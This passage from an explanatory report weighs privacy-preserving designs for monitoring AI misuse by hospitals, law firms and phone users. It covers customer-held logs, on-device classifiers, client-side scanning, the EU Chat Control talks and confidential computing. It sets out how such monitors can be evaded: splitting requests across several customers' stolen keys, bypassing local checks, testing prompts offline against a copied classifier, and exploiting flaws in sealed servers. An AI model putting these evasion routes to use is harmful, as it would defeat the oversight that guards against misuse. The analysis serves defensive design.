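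A wrongdoer who controls the storage can also destroy the evidence. OpenAI forbids customers to delete records early, but the customer's administrators run the storage account and could do so anyway. OpenAI should at least be able to tell from its index that a record is missing when the software tries to fetch it. The customer could also withdraw the encryption key, which would make every record unreadable at once, and blame a technical fault. Cloud companies sell storage with a lock that prevents even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date. Requiring that lock would prevent early deletion but not the loss of a key.

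A customer might also edit a record before sharing it in an appeal. OpenAI could detect this if its index included a digital fingerprint of each record, which is a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text would change the code. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about a patient, so a hospital would have little reason to object.

The companies can answer that they approve customers for these arrangements, so few will be dishonest. Both also keep their real-time checks and can end an arrangement. OpenAI can move a customer to storage on its own infrastructure, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its temporary exemption. These answers are reasonable for hospitals and banks but weaker for a small company that resells access, where either provider would be wise to insist on holding the records itself.

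### Attacks spread across several customers

An attack that uses several customers' accounts may also go undetected when customers hold their own records. Both companies say their systems should detect misuse coordinated across accounts, but one large customer can have many accounts, so the software could do this without ever comparing different customers' records. Comparing them would mean opening two separate stores, each with its own key, and many customers would see that as a breach of the separation they had asked for.

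In the earlier example, a provider added up the suspicion scores of 64 harmful requests from one source. Suppose the attacker instead divides the 64 requests equally among keys stolen from several hospitals, and the software can add up scores only within each hospital. The table shows the chance that at least one hospital gets an alert if the provider adjusts its threshold to keep the number of false alarms the same.

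| Hospitals whose keys the attacker uses | Requests through each | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 82% |
| 2 | 32 | 54% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 8 | 8 | 9% |

The calculation again assumes that scores vary independently, so the real figures would all be lower. A hospital that got an alert would also see only its own share of the attack. With eight hospitals involved, its staff would find eight odd requests and might well dismiss them.

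OpenAI can recover a little of this because it receives every alert's category and severity. If four hospitals had similar alerts in the same week, its staff could warn other hospitals. But this helps only if the separate parts are suspicious enough to trigger alerts. Under EFS, the hospitals would have to share what they found with each other. Hospitals and banks already have organisations that circulate warnings about cyberattacks, and a Safety Case should be fairly easy to share because it contains no prompts or answers.

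For Claude, the evidence is further divided by cloud platform. Amazon monitors Bedrock, Google monitors the version it manages, and Anthropic monitors its own platform, so an attacker with one stolen key for each would leave evidence in three places. Storing records at the provider doesn't completely avoid this problem, because even under the 30-day rule Amazon and Google kept the records in their own environments.

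### What anyone has measured

Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of alerts that turned out to be real. Anthropic's announcement quotes many satisfied customers, whose praise is good evidence that the arrangement meets their internal data rules. Wells Fargo, for example, approves of keeping custody of its logs while Anthropic runs the detection. But a bank can't easily judge how many attacks the software would miss.

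Academic tests are a better guide to detection, but only a rough one. A monitor that links sessions only within one customer would probably do better than Brown and colleagues' single-session monitor but worse than the one that linked many accounts. The tests also measured only whether the software raised an alarm, not whether a hospital's security officer would judge the alarm correctly from a report that omits the text.

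A provider could measure that by inserting simulated attacks into the traffic of a few willing hospitals, without telling the staff who handle alerts. It would count how many attacks triggered an alert, how many the staff recognised and how long they took to recognise them. It should also include some harmless toxicology questions to find out how often staff raise the alarm over their colleagues' work. Giving the same attacks to reviewers who can read the text would show how much the missing content matters. Anthropic offers both arrangements for the same models, so it could run this comparison during the beta.

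## Safety checks on the user's own device

With customer-held monitoring, the provider's software still reads stored copies of the customer's requests. A check that runs on the user's phone, computer or local server avoids this, because it examines the text before the request is sent and again when the answer comes back. Such checks work well when the user wants protection, for example from a scam or from hidden instructions in an email, but badly when the user is trying to misuse the model, because the user controls the device. Checks on a server managed by a hospital or law firm fall somewhere in between.

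### Running the whole model or only the check

A hospital can download a model and run it on its own computers. Requests then never leave the building, so no provider can store them, read them or hand them to a court. But the hospital also loses the provider's abuse monitoring and real-time classifiers, and has only the checks it installs itself.

Memory is a serious obstacle on phones. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for fitting whole models onto them. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and storing each one in fewer bits saves memory. Nexus made the best use of a phone's memory by running the largest model that would fit at three or four bits per parameter. Everyday use still slowed the phones, and the tests covered texts of only about 1,200 tokens (perhaps 900 words). The notes on a long hospital stay could easily be longer.

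A local model may also need a separate safety model, which roughly doubles the computing resources required, according to *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). The paper's alternative is to train a short sequence of numbers that the phone adds to each prompt to make the main model behave more safely. This takes less than 1% more memory and less than 10% more computation, but it doesn't produce a separate score that could trigger a warning or a report.

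The other option is to leave the large model with the provider and put only a small classifier on the device. The provider's real-time classifiers still run, even under zero data retention (ZDR), so a local classifier that reads the same single request adds fairly little. A local check can do more if it has access to earlier conversations, which a doctor's computer can store but a provider with ZDR doesn't keep. It can also stop a request before any patient data leaves the hospital.

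### From text to decision

Suppose a doctor asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller. The hospital's software first passes the question to the local classifier. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes one of the simplest designs. A small language model takes about 35 milliseconds to convert the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A much simpler program then turns the list into a score in another two or three milliseconds.

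The software compares the score with one or more thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hospital might set it to block requests that score above 0.95, warn the doctor about others above 0.6, and send the rest without comment. The threshold for warnings can be lower because the doctor can dismiss a mistaken warning with one click, while a mistaken block could delay treatment. Besides warning or blocking, the software could report the request to the hospital's security officer or the provider, with or without its text. When the answer arrives, the software can check it in the same way before displaying it.

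The threshold for flagging text can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle category for borderline text, which the customer can treat as either safe or harmful. Researchers often rate such models by F1, a score out of 100 that is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful texts flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are right). In the tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026), treating borderline prompts as harmful lowered the smallest Qwen3Guard model's F1 from 81 to 74. In the multilingual tests reported in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same change raised it from 61 to 79. A hospital would therefore need to try both settings on its own requests.

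### Size, speed and accuracy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that anyone can download, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes a written policy as input along with the text to be checked and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, whereas many safety models learn a fixed set of categories in training. A hospital could write a rule that lets its poisons unit ask about overdoses, and change it the same afternoon. At four bits per parameter, the smaller version would take up about 10 gigabytes, which is too much for most phones but manageable for a hospital server.

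OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The smaller model did this for 43.6% of texts, the larger for 46.3%, and a similar model that OpenAI uses internally for 52.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that the models can be slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which texts its internal model should examine, and a hospital could do the same.

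The table compares these models with three others that customers can run themselves. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard come from OpenAI's own test set and the rest come from *RealGuard*, so figures from the two sources are not directly comparable.

| Safety model | Parameters | Time per check | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 120 billion | Not given | 83 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | Not given | 83 |
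| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 62 ms | 66 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 29 ms | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba) | 0.6 billion | 33 ms | 74 or 81 |

The smallest model beat two that are more than ten times its size. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an even smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters, that is unusually accurate for its size. The paper also reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did substantially worse than several smaller models. Good safety models can therefore be small enough to run on a phone.

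Speed is a bigger problem, because many published times come from data-centre hardware. The smallest model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) takes about 8 milliseconds and 1 gigabyte of memory on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. But on an ordinary computer processor, safety models with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026).

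*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a rare measurement of safety checks running on a phone. Its model checks each action by an AI agent that operates the phone's apps before the agent carries it out. A checker in the cloud would have to receive every screen, including payments, messages and medical records. On a high-end phone chip, the local check took a median of 4.7 seconds, slightly less than the 5.1 seconds for Google's cloud-hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across 110 test tasks, the model cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, while completed tasks rose from 48 to 58.

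A wait of nearly five seconds is acceptable before a bank transfer but would be irritating before every tap. The phone also limits how much text the checker can read at once, so it may miss evidence from many steps earlier that an action is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues designed their model partly to deal with this problem.

### Results on medical and legal text

A safety model's scores on general tests are a poor guide to how it will perform in a hospital or law firm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Many were phrased like ordinary clinical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of them, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%.

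Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. If those rates held for a hospital's 500 discharge summaries a week, Llama Guard would wrongly block about 32 of them and ShieldGemma six or seven. Li and colleagues also criticise safety models for blocking without offering safe help. A patient who asks about an overdose, for example, needs to be directed to someone who can help.

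ShieldGemma did far worse on legal material. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety models and services on harms drawn from professional rules and other policies. The legal examples included forged documents, fabricated evidence and fraudulent court filings. The tests also used safe examples, generated as counterparts to the harmful ones on the same topics. The false alarms in the table's last column are calculated from the published F1 and recall, assuming equal numbers of safe and harmful examples.

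| Safety model | Parameters | Harmful legal examples caught | Safe ones wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 3 billion | 74% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 5 billion | 51% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 8 billion | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 1 billion | 47% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 0% | Unknown |

The smallest Llama Guard model flagged safe and harmful examples about equally often, so its flags would not help a law firm tell the two apart. The same model ranked first in *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), where it detected 76% of threats using less than a gigabyte of memory, but a high detection rate is of little use if a model flags harmless text just as often.

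Some large commercial services also did poorly on the legal examples. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 33% of the harmful ones, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught only 0.3%. This is probably because developers train most safety models to recognise violence, hatred and similar harms, while a forged contract looks much like a genuine one. A firm that wants a local check should test it on its own documents first. IBM's 3-billion-parameter model is the most promising in the table, but it would still interrupt lawyers often if it flagged close to 11% of their ordinary work.

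### Checks that protect the phone's owner

Apple and Google already run safety checks on consumer phones. Apple's Communication Safety checks pictures that a child sends or receives for nudity. The check runs on the phone, which blurs the picture if it detects nudity and offers the child advice and a chance to stop. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 security researchers, describes the version Apple first announced, which would also have notified the parents of children under 13. Apple dropped the parental notification before it released the feature.

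Google offers scam detection on some Android phones. During a call, a small model on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urgently demanding a transfer. If it detects one, the phone alerts the user. Google has a similar check for text messages. The analysis stays on the phone, but a user who reports a suspicious conversation shares recent messages with Google.

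Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, proposed much the same design to detect grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Both worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security centre. A model on the child's phone would detect a conversation heading towards danger, warn the child and encourage them to report it to human moderators. The company would see the messages only if the child reported them. Levy and Robinson argued that tampering matters little here because the intended victim has no reason to disable the warning.

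The same reasoning applies to some dangers in confidential AI work. A check on a doctor's phone could warn her before she pastes a patient's notes into a personal account. A check on a lawyer's computer could look for hidden instructions in an incoming email before the firm's assistant reads it. Both users benefit from the check, so they will probably leave it on.

### When the user wants to avoid the check

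Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has a strong motive to remove the safety check. The check is harder to remove from a hospital-managed server that all staff must send their requests through than from a private phone.

| | Private phone | Hospital-managed server | Provider's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the check | The phone's owner | The hospital's administrators | The provider's staff |
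| Who can copy the classifier | Anyone with the phone | Administrators, or an intruder | The provider's staff, or an intruder |
| When an update takes effect | When the owner's phone installs it | When the hospital approves it | As soon as the provider releases it |
| Whose requests the check can link | One person's | All the hospital's staff | Many customers', if the provider stores them |

If a safety check is built into one app on a phone, the owner can avoid it by using another app, without altering any software. The phone's maker could build the check into the operating system instead, but a faulty or malicious check there could expose everything on the phone.

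A hospital can stop its doctors from bypassing the server by blocking direct connections from its network to the AI provider. This doesn't stop someone who steals the hospital's API key and sends requests from elsewhere. The provider could prevent this by accepting the key only from the hospital's network addresses. Neither measure helps if the hospital's managers are the ones misusing the AI, because they can order the administrators to turn the check off.

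An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test prompts on their own computer, where the provider can't see the failed attempts. If the attacker tested them on the provider's server instead, the provider may notice a thousand failures and suspend the account. At Reflex-Guard's median speed of about 41 milliseconds per prompt, one computer could test two million variants in a day, and the attacker would then send only one that passed.

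Apple's experience suggests that attackers could soon get a copy of detection software installed on users' devices. In 2021, outsiders took barely two weeks to extract NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching software, from iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made harmless pictures that it would wrongly match. Abelson and colleagues also describe experiments by Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of images evade this type of software. Text classifiers have similar weaknesses. Kang and colleagues tested 19 systems, and all were vulnerable to prompts that a program had refined to fool them.

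Studying one classifier can also help an attacker fool others, since changes that confuse one image-matching program often confuse others. A provider would therefore be unwise to put its own weapons classifier on customers' phones. Attackers might also extract some of the classifier's training examples, as researchers have repeatedly done with other models. Running the classifier on a hospital server exposes it to fewer people, but it can't be kept secret if it is a model that anyone can download. The hospital can still keep its thresholds and written policy private.

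Updates reach phones slowly. Spam filters may need changes every day to keep up with spammers, and a check against misuse could need similarly frequent updates. But many older Android phones no longer receive updates, as Abelson and colleagues point out. A hospital can update its server for everyone at once, though testing each change as carefully as it should may take weeks. A hospital using gpt-oss-safeguard could respond to some new dangers by editing the policy without changing the model.

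A check on one phone also can't compare its owner's requests with anyone else's. If five people each ask for one piece of a plan, each phone checks only one ordinary question. A hospital server can link requests from all its staff over several months, provided the hospital keeps them. It could detect a gradual build-up on one account, or two accounts working on the same plan, even if the provider stored nothing. It couldn't link those requests with ones from another hospital, and someone would have to read the alerts.

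### Silent checks and reporting checks

A silent check blocks a request or warns the user without alerting anyone else. This is all that many privacy-minded customers want, but it gives the provider no oversight, because its staff never learn that a user has tried the same dangerous request fifty times. They also can't count false alarms, so they don't know whether the check needs improving.

A reporting check gives the provider some of this information, but a lack of reports could mean either that nobody has tried anything harmful or that the people who did had disabled the check. The device could regularly confirm that its check is running, but altered software could send the same confirmation. The provider would need proof from the hardware that the software is unaltered.

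Even an honest report has to contain enough to act on. Levy and Robinson argue that if a system judges people from account data and doesn't pass on any messages, the police would receive a tip amounting to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", without evidence or explanation, and could hardly justify an arrest or surveillance on that basis. A provider that gets only a category from a hospital's server is in a similar position, although suspending an account takes much less evidence than arresting someone.

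A device could wait for several flags before reporting anything. Suppose a doctor sends 2,000 requests a year, a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and the device reports her only after 30 flags in a year. She will get about two false flags and will almost certainly never be reported. But if the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a toxicologist's 2,000 requests, he will get about 100 flags and reach the limit in under four months. The rule would protect most hospital staff from false reports but still report the specialists who most often ask dangerous-sounding questions for good reasons.

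Sending reports to the hospital instead of the AI provider avoids giving the provider patient data, and the hospital's security officer can ask the toxicologist what he was doing. But the hospital could also learn that a nurse it employs had asked a private question about depression or drug use. It could reduce this risk by having a doctor outside the nurse's department read such reports, or by excluding questions about users' own health from reporting.

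### Apple's 2021 plan

Client-side scanning is the general name for checks that search a person's device for forbidden material and report it. Most of the debate is about images of child sexual abuse in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The messaging company can't scan these messages on its servers, so the main alternative is to scan them on the phone before encryption or after decryption.

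In August 2021, Apple proposed the first such system meant for global use, although it covered photos that users were backing up to Apple's cloud, not messages. The phone would calculate a short fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would add a fingerprint to the list only if child-protection organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it. Encryption would hide any match from the phone's owner, and from Apple until about 30 photos had matched. Apple's server would then decrypt low-resolution copies of those photos and check them with a second, secret fingerprinting method. An Apple employee would review the photos that still matched before anyone contacted the authorities.

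The attacks on NeuralHash began almost at once. Apple postponed the launch, then abandoned the plan in December 2022. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a post on his software blog, quotes a reader who distinguishes this kind of scanning, which is meant to catch adults who share abuse images, from Communication Safety, which is meant to keep children from sending and receiving nude pictures.

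### "Bugs in our Pockets" and its critics

Abelson and colleagues wrote their report in response to Apple's plan and to governments that wanted to go further. They praised Apple for publishing its design and accepted that it had used some of the best engineers. They objected mainly that client-side scanning, unlike antivirus software, works against the device's owner, and does so on everyone's device, whether or not the owner is suspected of anything. They regarded this as automated mass interception of private communications, spread across millions of phones.

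The report also argued that no technical measure would limit the scanning to child abuse images. A government could order a company to add photos of protesters to the list of images to search for, and outsiders couldn't inspect the list because the abuse images are illegal. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule would fail if two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, submitted the same pictures. The report's most persuasive example is Green Dam, a program that China ordered installed on new computers in 2009. Its makers presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political and religious phrases and reported users who typed them. Its bugs also let any website a user visited take over the computer.

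Finally, according to the report, scanning would probably not catch many offenders. They could alter their images to avoid detection, or flood the system with harmless pictures that triggered it. If a scanner wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, a large messaging service would have to review millions of messages a day.

Levy and Robinson, the report's best-known critics, found "no reason why client side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely" in many situations. They pointed out that several independent people check a report before the police receive it, which guards against false matches. They suggested that child-protection organisations around the world keep one consistent list of images to stop governments from adding other pictures, with cryptographic proof and private audits to show that it contains only abuse images. They accepted that offenders would tamper with their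 phones, but thought companies could make this harder. They also weighed the harms of scanning against the harms of not scanning. In 2021, more than 6,500 people in Britain were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, though the data could not show how many of these cases began with a company's report.

Their answer is convincing for grooming warnings, where the child decides whether to report, but weaker for secret reports about the phone's owner. Cryptography can prove that a list hasn't changed since the auditors approved it, but it can't stop a government from changing the law on what the list must include. Levy and Robinson thought the legal and policy problems were probably harder than the technical ones, although they believed both could be solved.

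Scanning requests to an AI provider is less intrusive than Apple's plan in one respect. The provider already decrypts each request and runs classifiers on it, so reporting one doesn't intrude on a previously private space. The objections apply much more strongly to a model that runs entirely on the phone. A person might use such a model like a diary, and a check that reported what they typed would be close to the surveillance that Abelson and colleagues feared.

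Scanning requests is harder to do fairly than scanning for known images. Apple's safeguards depended on a list of images that people had already confirmed to be illegal. There is no comparable list of dangerous requests, so a classifier has to judge what each request means. Abelson and colleagues warned that scanning messages for words about guns and drugs would flag law-abiding hunters and writers. It would also flag legitimate work by a hospital's poisons unit or a defence lawyer's office.

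### The EU proposal in December 2026

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 to detect child sexual abuse material online, including in encrypted messages. Opponents call the proposal Chat Control. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises the negotiations up to late November. An interim law lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted ones. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude those from the permanent law too.

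The main disagreement was about whom companies may scan. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wanted to allow only searches for known material that were aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Supporters of wider scanning argued that legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from looking for abuse. Opponents replied that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning hadn't clearly shown mass scanning to be proportionate.

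The protection for encrypted messages became less certain in early December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate. It would remove the express protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encryption. The proposal would not require companies to do so.

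National ambassadors discussed the negotiations on December 2, and negotiators plan to finish on December 8, though Reuter considers this far from certain. Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU reached agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). If the talks fail, the interim law stays in force until 2028.

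The rules cover messages between people, so they probably wouldn't apply to a doctor's request to an AI model, but they could affect the phones lawyers use to write to clients. The German Bar Association wants scanning to require a judge's order, to be limited to individual suspects and known abuse images, and to leave lawyers' communications confidential. General scanning would be hard to reconcile with that confidentiality, because software that can't already identify a lawyer's clients would have to scan a message's contents to determine whether it was privileged.

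## Safety checks inside sealed hardware

A safety check on a user's own device keeps text away from the provider, but the user can remove the check. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both tampering by users and snooping by the provider's staff, by running the check in a protected area of the provider's server. Apple, Google and Meta use this technology in consumer products. So far they have used it to block individual requests, and it has done little to restore the cross-request monitoring that privacy modes remove.

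### Sealing a program and proving what it is

Ordinary encryption protects text while it is being sent or stored, but a computer normally has to decrypt the text to work on it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it from memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't read, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a secure enclave. AMD and Intel build the feature into server processors, and Nvidia has a version for its GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it.

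A provider could seal a program that sends every patient's notes somewhere else, so a hospital needs to check which program is running before it sends any data. Remote attestation makes this possible. When the program starts, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key specific to that chip. The hospital's software sends data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved versions.

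Attestation can also show that a safety check is in place. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, suggests that preventing misuse may not require collecting chats. Instead, every run of a model could be required to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging.

### One request, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a service handles a request. A doctor in a poisons unit might use a similar service to ask about an overdose.

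1. Her device obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that she is an authorised user without revealing which one. It contacts the service through another company's relay, which hides her network address.
2. The server sends its attestation, which includes a random value that her device has just supplied, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. Her device checks the fingerprint against a log that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains.
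3. Her device encrypts the question with a key that only it and the sealed program hold.
4. The program decrypts the question and passes it to a safety classifier. If the classifier allows it, the model writes an answer, and a second classifier can check that too.
5. The program encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps no copy. If the doctor asks a follow-up question, her device sends the earlier turns again.

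The designers decide what else may leave the sealed area. Meta exports numerical counters, rough measurements such as total processor use, and only those log messages that match approved patterns. Its engineers can't log in to inspect the sealed area. The log filters are part of the program, so attestation covers them as well.

Web searches are an important exception. To get current information, Meta's model sends a query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and lets users turn searching off. It also limits each query to 100 characters, though that can be enough to identify a patient.

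A provider could also program the sealed area to release safety alerts. These might contain only a daily count of refusals, a customer's name with a category of concern, or the flagged text itself. If the provider published the code, the hospital could have an expert check the rules for what gets released before sending anything. That would be better evidence than the audit log for a customer's encryption key, which can't show what the software did with the text.

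### What Apple, Google and Meta check

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user can see the data, "not even Apple staff", and that the system keeps none of it after answering, even for debugging. In 2026 the company extended the service to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new arrangement's security but doesn't mention any checks for abuse. Apple may well run some, and it promises to publish all the service's software, so outside researchers could look for them.

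Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for Android phones. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed it for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, sealed servers called AI Safety Modules check that the answer complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that a user's identity is never sent with the request. A separate server limits how much each device can use the service, so Google can slow down someone who sends thousands of requests even though it doesn't know what they ask.

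Meta's service summarises WhatsApp messages and, since May 2026, has run a private chatbot called Incognito Chat. Some of its models classify what users send, but Meta tries not to learn the results. It hides the amount of traffic between the main program and the classifiers because this could reveal how a message was classified. NCC Group (2025) also lists an "Output Guard" model among the parts of the summarising service it audited. According to Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, the Incognito Chat model steers users who raise harmful topics towards helpful information, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding.

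| Service | Safety checks the company or its auditors describe | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | None in the 2026 announcement | No user content |
| Google Private AI Compute | A filter on answers | Anonymous statistics; how much each device uses the service |
| Meta Private Processing | Classifiers on inputs; a guard model on summaries; refusals in Incognito Chat | Approved log messages and counters; web searches without the user's identity |

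These designs can block a dangerous answer, but they make it very hard to investigate the person who asked for it. When Incognito Chat stops responding, the user can probably start again, because the server keeps no record and the phone deletes the chat when the user leaves. Meta would have no text to base a ban on. If the user who later attacked Tumbler Ridge had used such a service, no reviewer would have seen her conversations.

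The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* defends Meta's decision to limit safety systems that depend on people reviewing flagged chats. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that questions to an AI should stay private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for its answers (eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*). His concern applies strongly to medical advice, because if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the only readable copy may disappear from the patient's phone. WhatsApp can produce a report of what Private Processing received and answered, but users have to switch this on.

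Hospitals and law firms don't need all of this anonymity. A hospital already has an account, a contract and duties to keep records, so a sealed service could report to the provider which hospital triggered an alert while still hiding the patient's notes.

### OpenAI's case and its difficulties

Tetali argued for private safety checks at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. He said people treat safety and privacy as a trade-off because they assume that safety requires broad access to users' data. With encryption, confidential computing and attestation, a provider could run strong safeguards without making human access routine. Customers could also audit these technical limits, which he considers stronger than a written policy alone.

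OpenAI has begun to test part of this idea. On November 25, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers was trying Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the product is at an early "alpha" stage and has no published price.

The argument is convincing for checks that software can complete alone. Sealed hardware could improve on customer-held monitoring. In the earlier example, an attacker who spread requests across eight hospitals usually went unnoticed because no program could add up the scores from all of them. Each hospital might let a sealed program open its records after checking the program's attestation. The program could compare all eight sets without showing any hospital's notes to the others or to the provider. It would still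 have to detect that the requests belonged together. None of the three consumer services does anything like this cross-checking.

Besides appeals, Tetali lists several other unsolved challenges, including the trust boundary, which separates the people and equipment a customer must trust from those it needn't. Google designs the chips that run its models and also controls the system that approves the software. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still extract their data if it decided to. A hospital worried about curious staff at the provider would probably accept this, but a law firm worried about court orders might ask whether a judge could make the provider change the software, and whether the firm would notice.

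Meta releases a new version of its base system every week, and few hospitals could inspect each one. They would have to rely on outside researchers, who can examine Meta's code but not its models or their standing instructions. Attestation can therefore prove that a particular safety classifier is running, but not that it works well.

Tetali's list also includes incidents and operational trade-offs. Restrictions on logs and remote access protect patients, but they slow down engineers investigating why a service gave a harmful answer. A service that discards every request can give an investigator only approved log messages, so the hospital would have to provide the rest from its own records.

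### How the protection can fail

Most of the known failures come from software around or inside the sealed area. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch security audit that found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Meta's system loaded some settings after the processor had taken the program's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into one sealed area reuse its attestation indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before launch, and the other eight were minor.

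Trail of Bits blamed the implementation, not the basic idea, and warned that other companies were likely to make similar mistakes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports two breaches at smaller providers that November. At Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the sealed hardware gave no protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker reached a control function that had no password and ran malicious code inside the sealed area. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August.

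The NEAR AI breach shows the main limit of attestation. The hardware can correctly report that a server started with the approved software, but that software may contain a flaw that lets an attacker in. An attacker inside a sealed service could read patients' notes and might also disable the safety classifier. Strict limits on logging could make it harder for the provider's staff to notice the intrusion.

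Researchers have also published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's systems. Typically, an attacker with access to the server connects equipment between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted data. Some of these attacks have recovered the keys used for attestation, which could let an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia GPUs it uses don't encrypt their own memory or the fast links between them. It relies partly on the chips' packaging and speed to make interception difficult.

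Companies can reduce this risk by guarding their data centres and accepting attestations only from machines they have registered. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware in its service and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from at least two independent suppliers. Even with these precautions, the customer has to trust whoever guards the building. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

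### Running costs and computing on encrypted data

Sealing a model slows it only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for the largest models. The study came from Phala, which sells sealed services, and results may differ on newer hardware. Privacy rules can also slow responses. Meta discards the model's intermediate calculations after each request, so the model has to process the whole conversation again whenever the user sends a message. *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that WhatsApp had to reduce delays wherever it could to make Incognito Chat usable.

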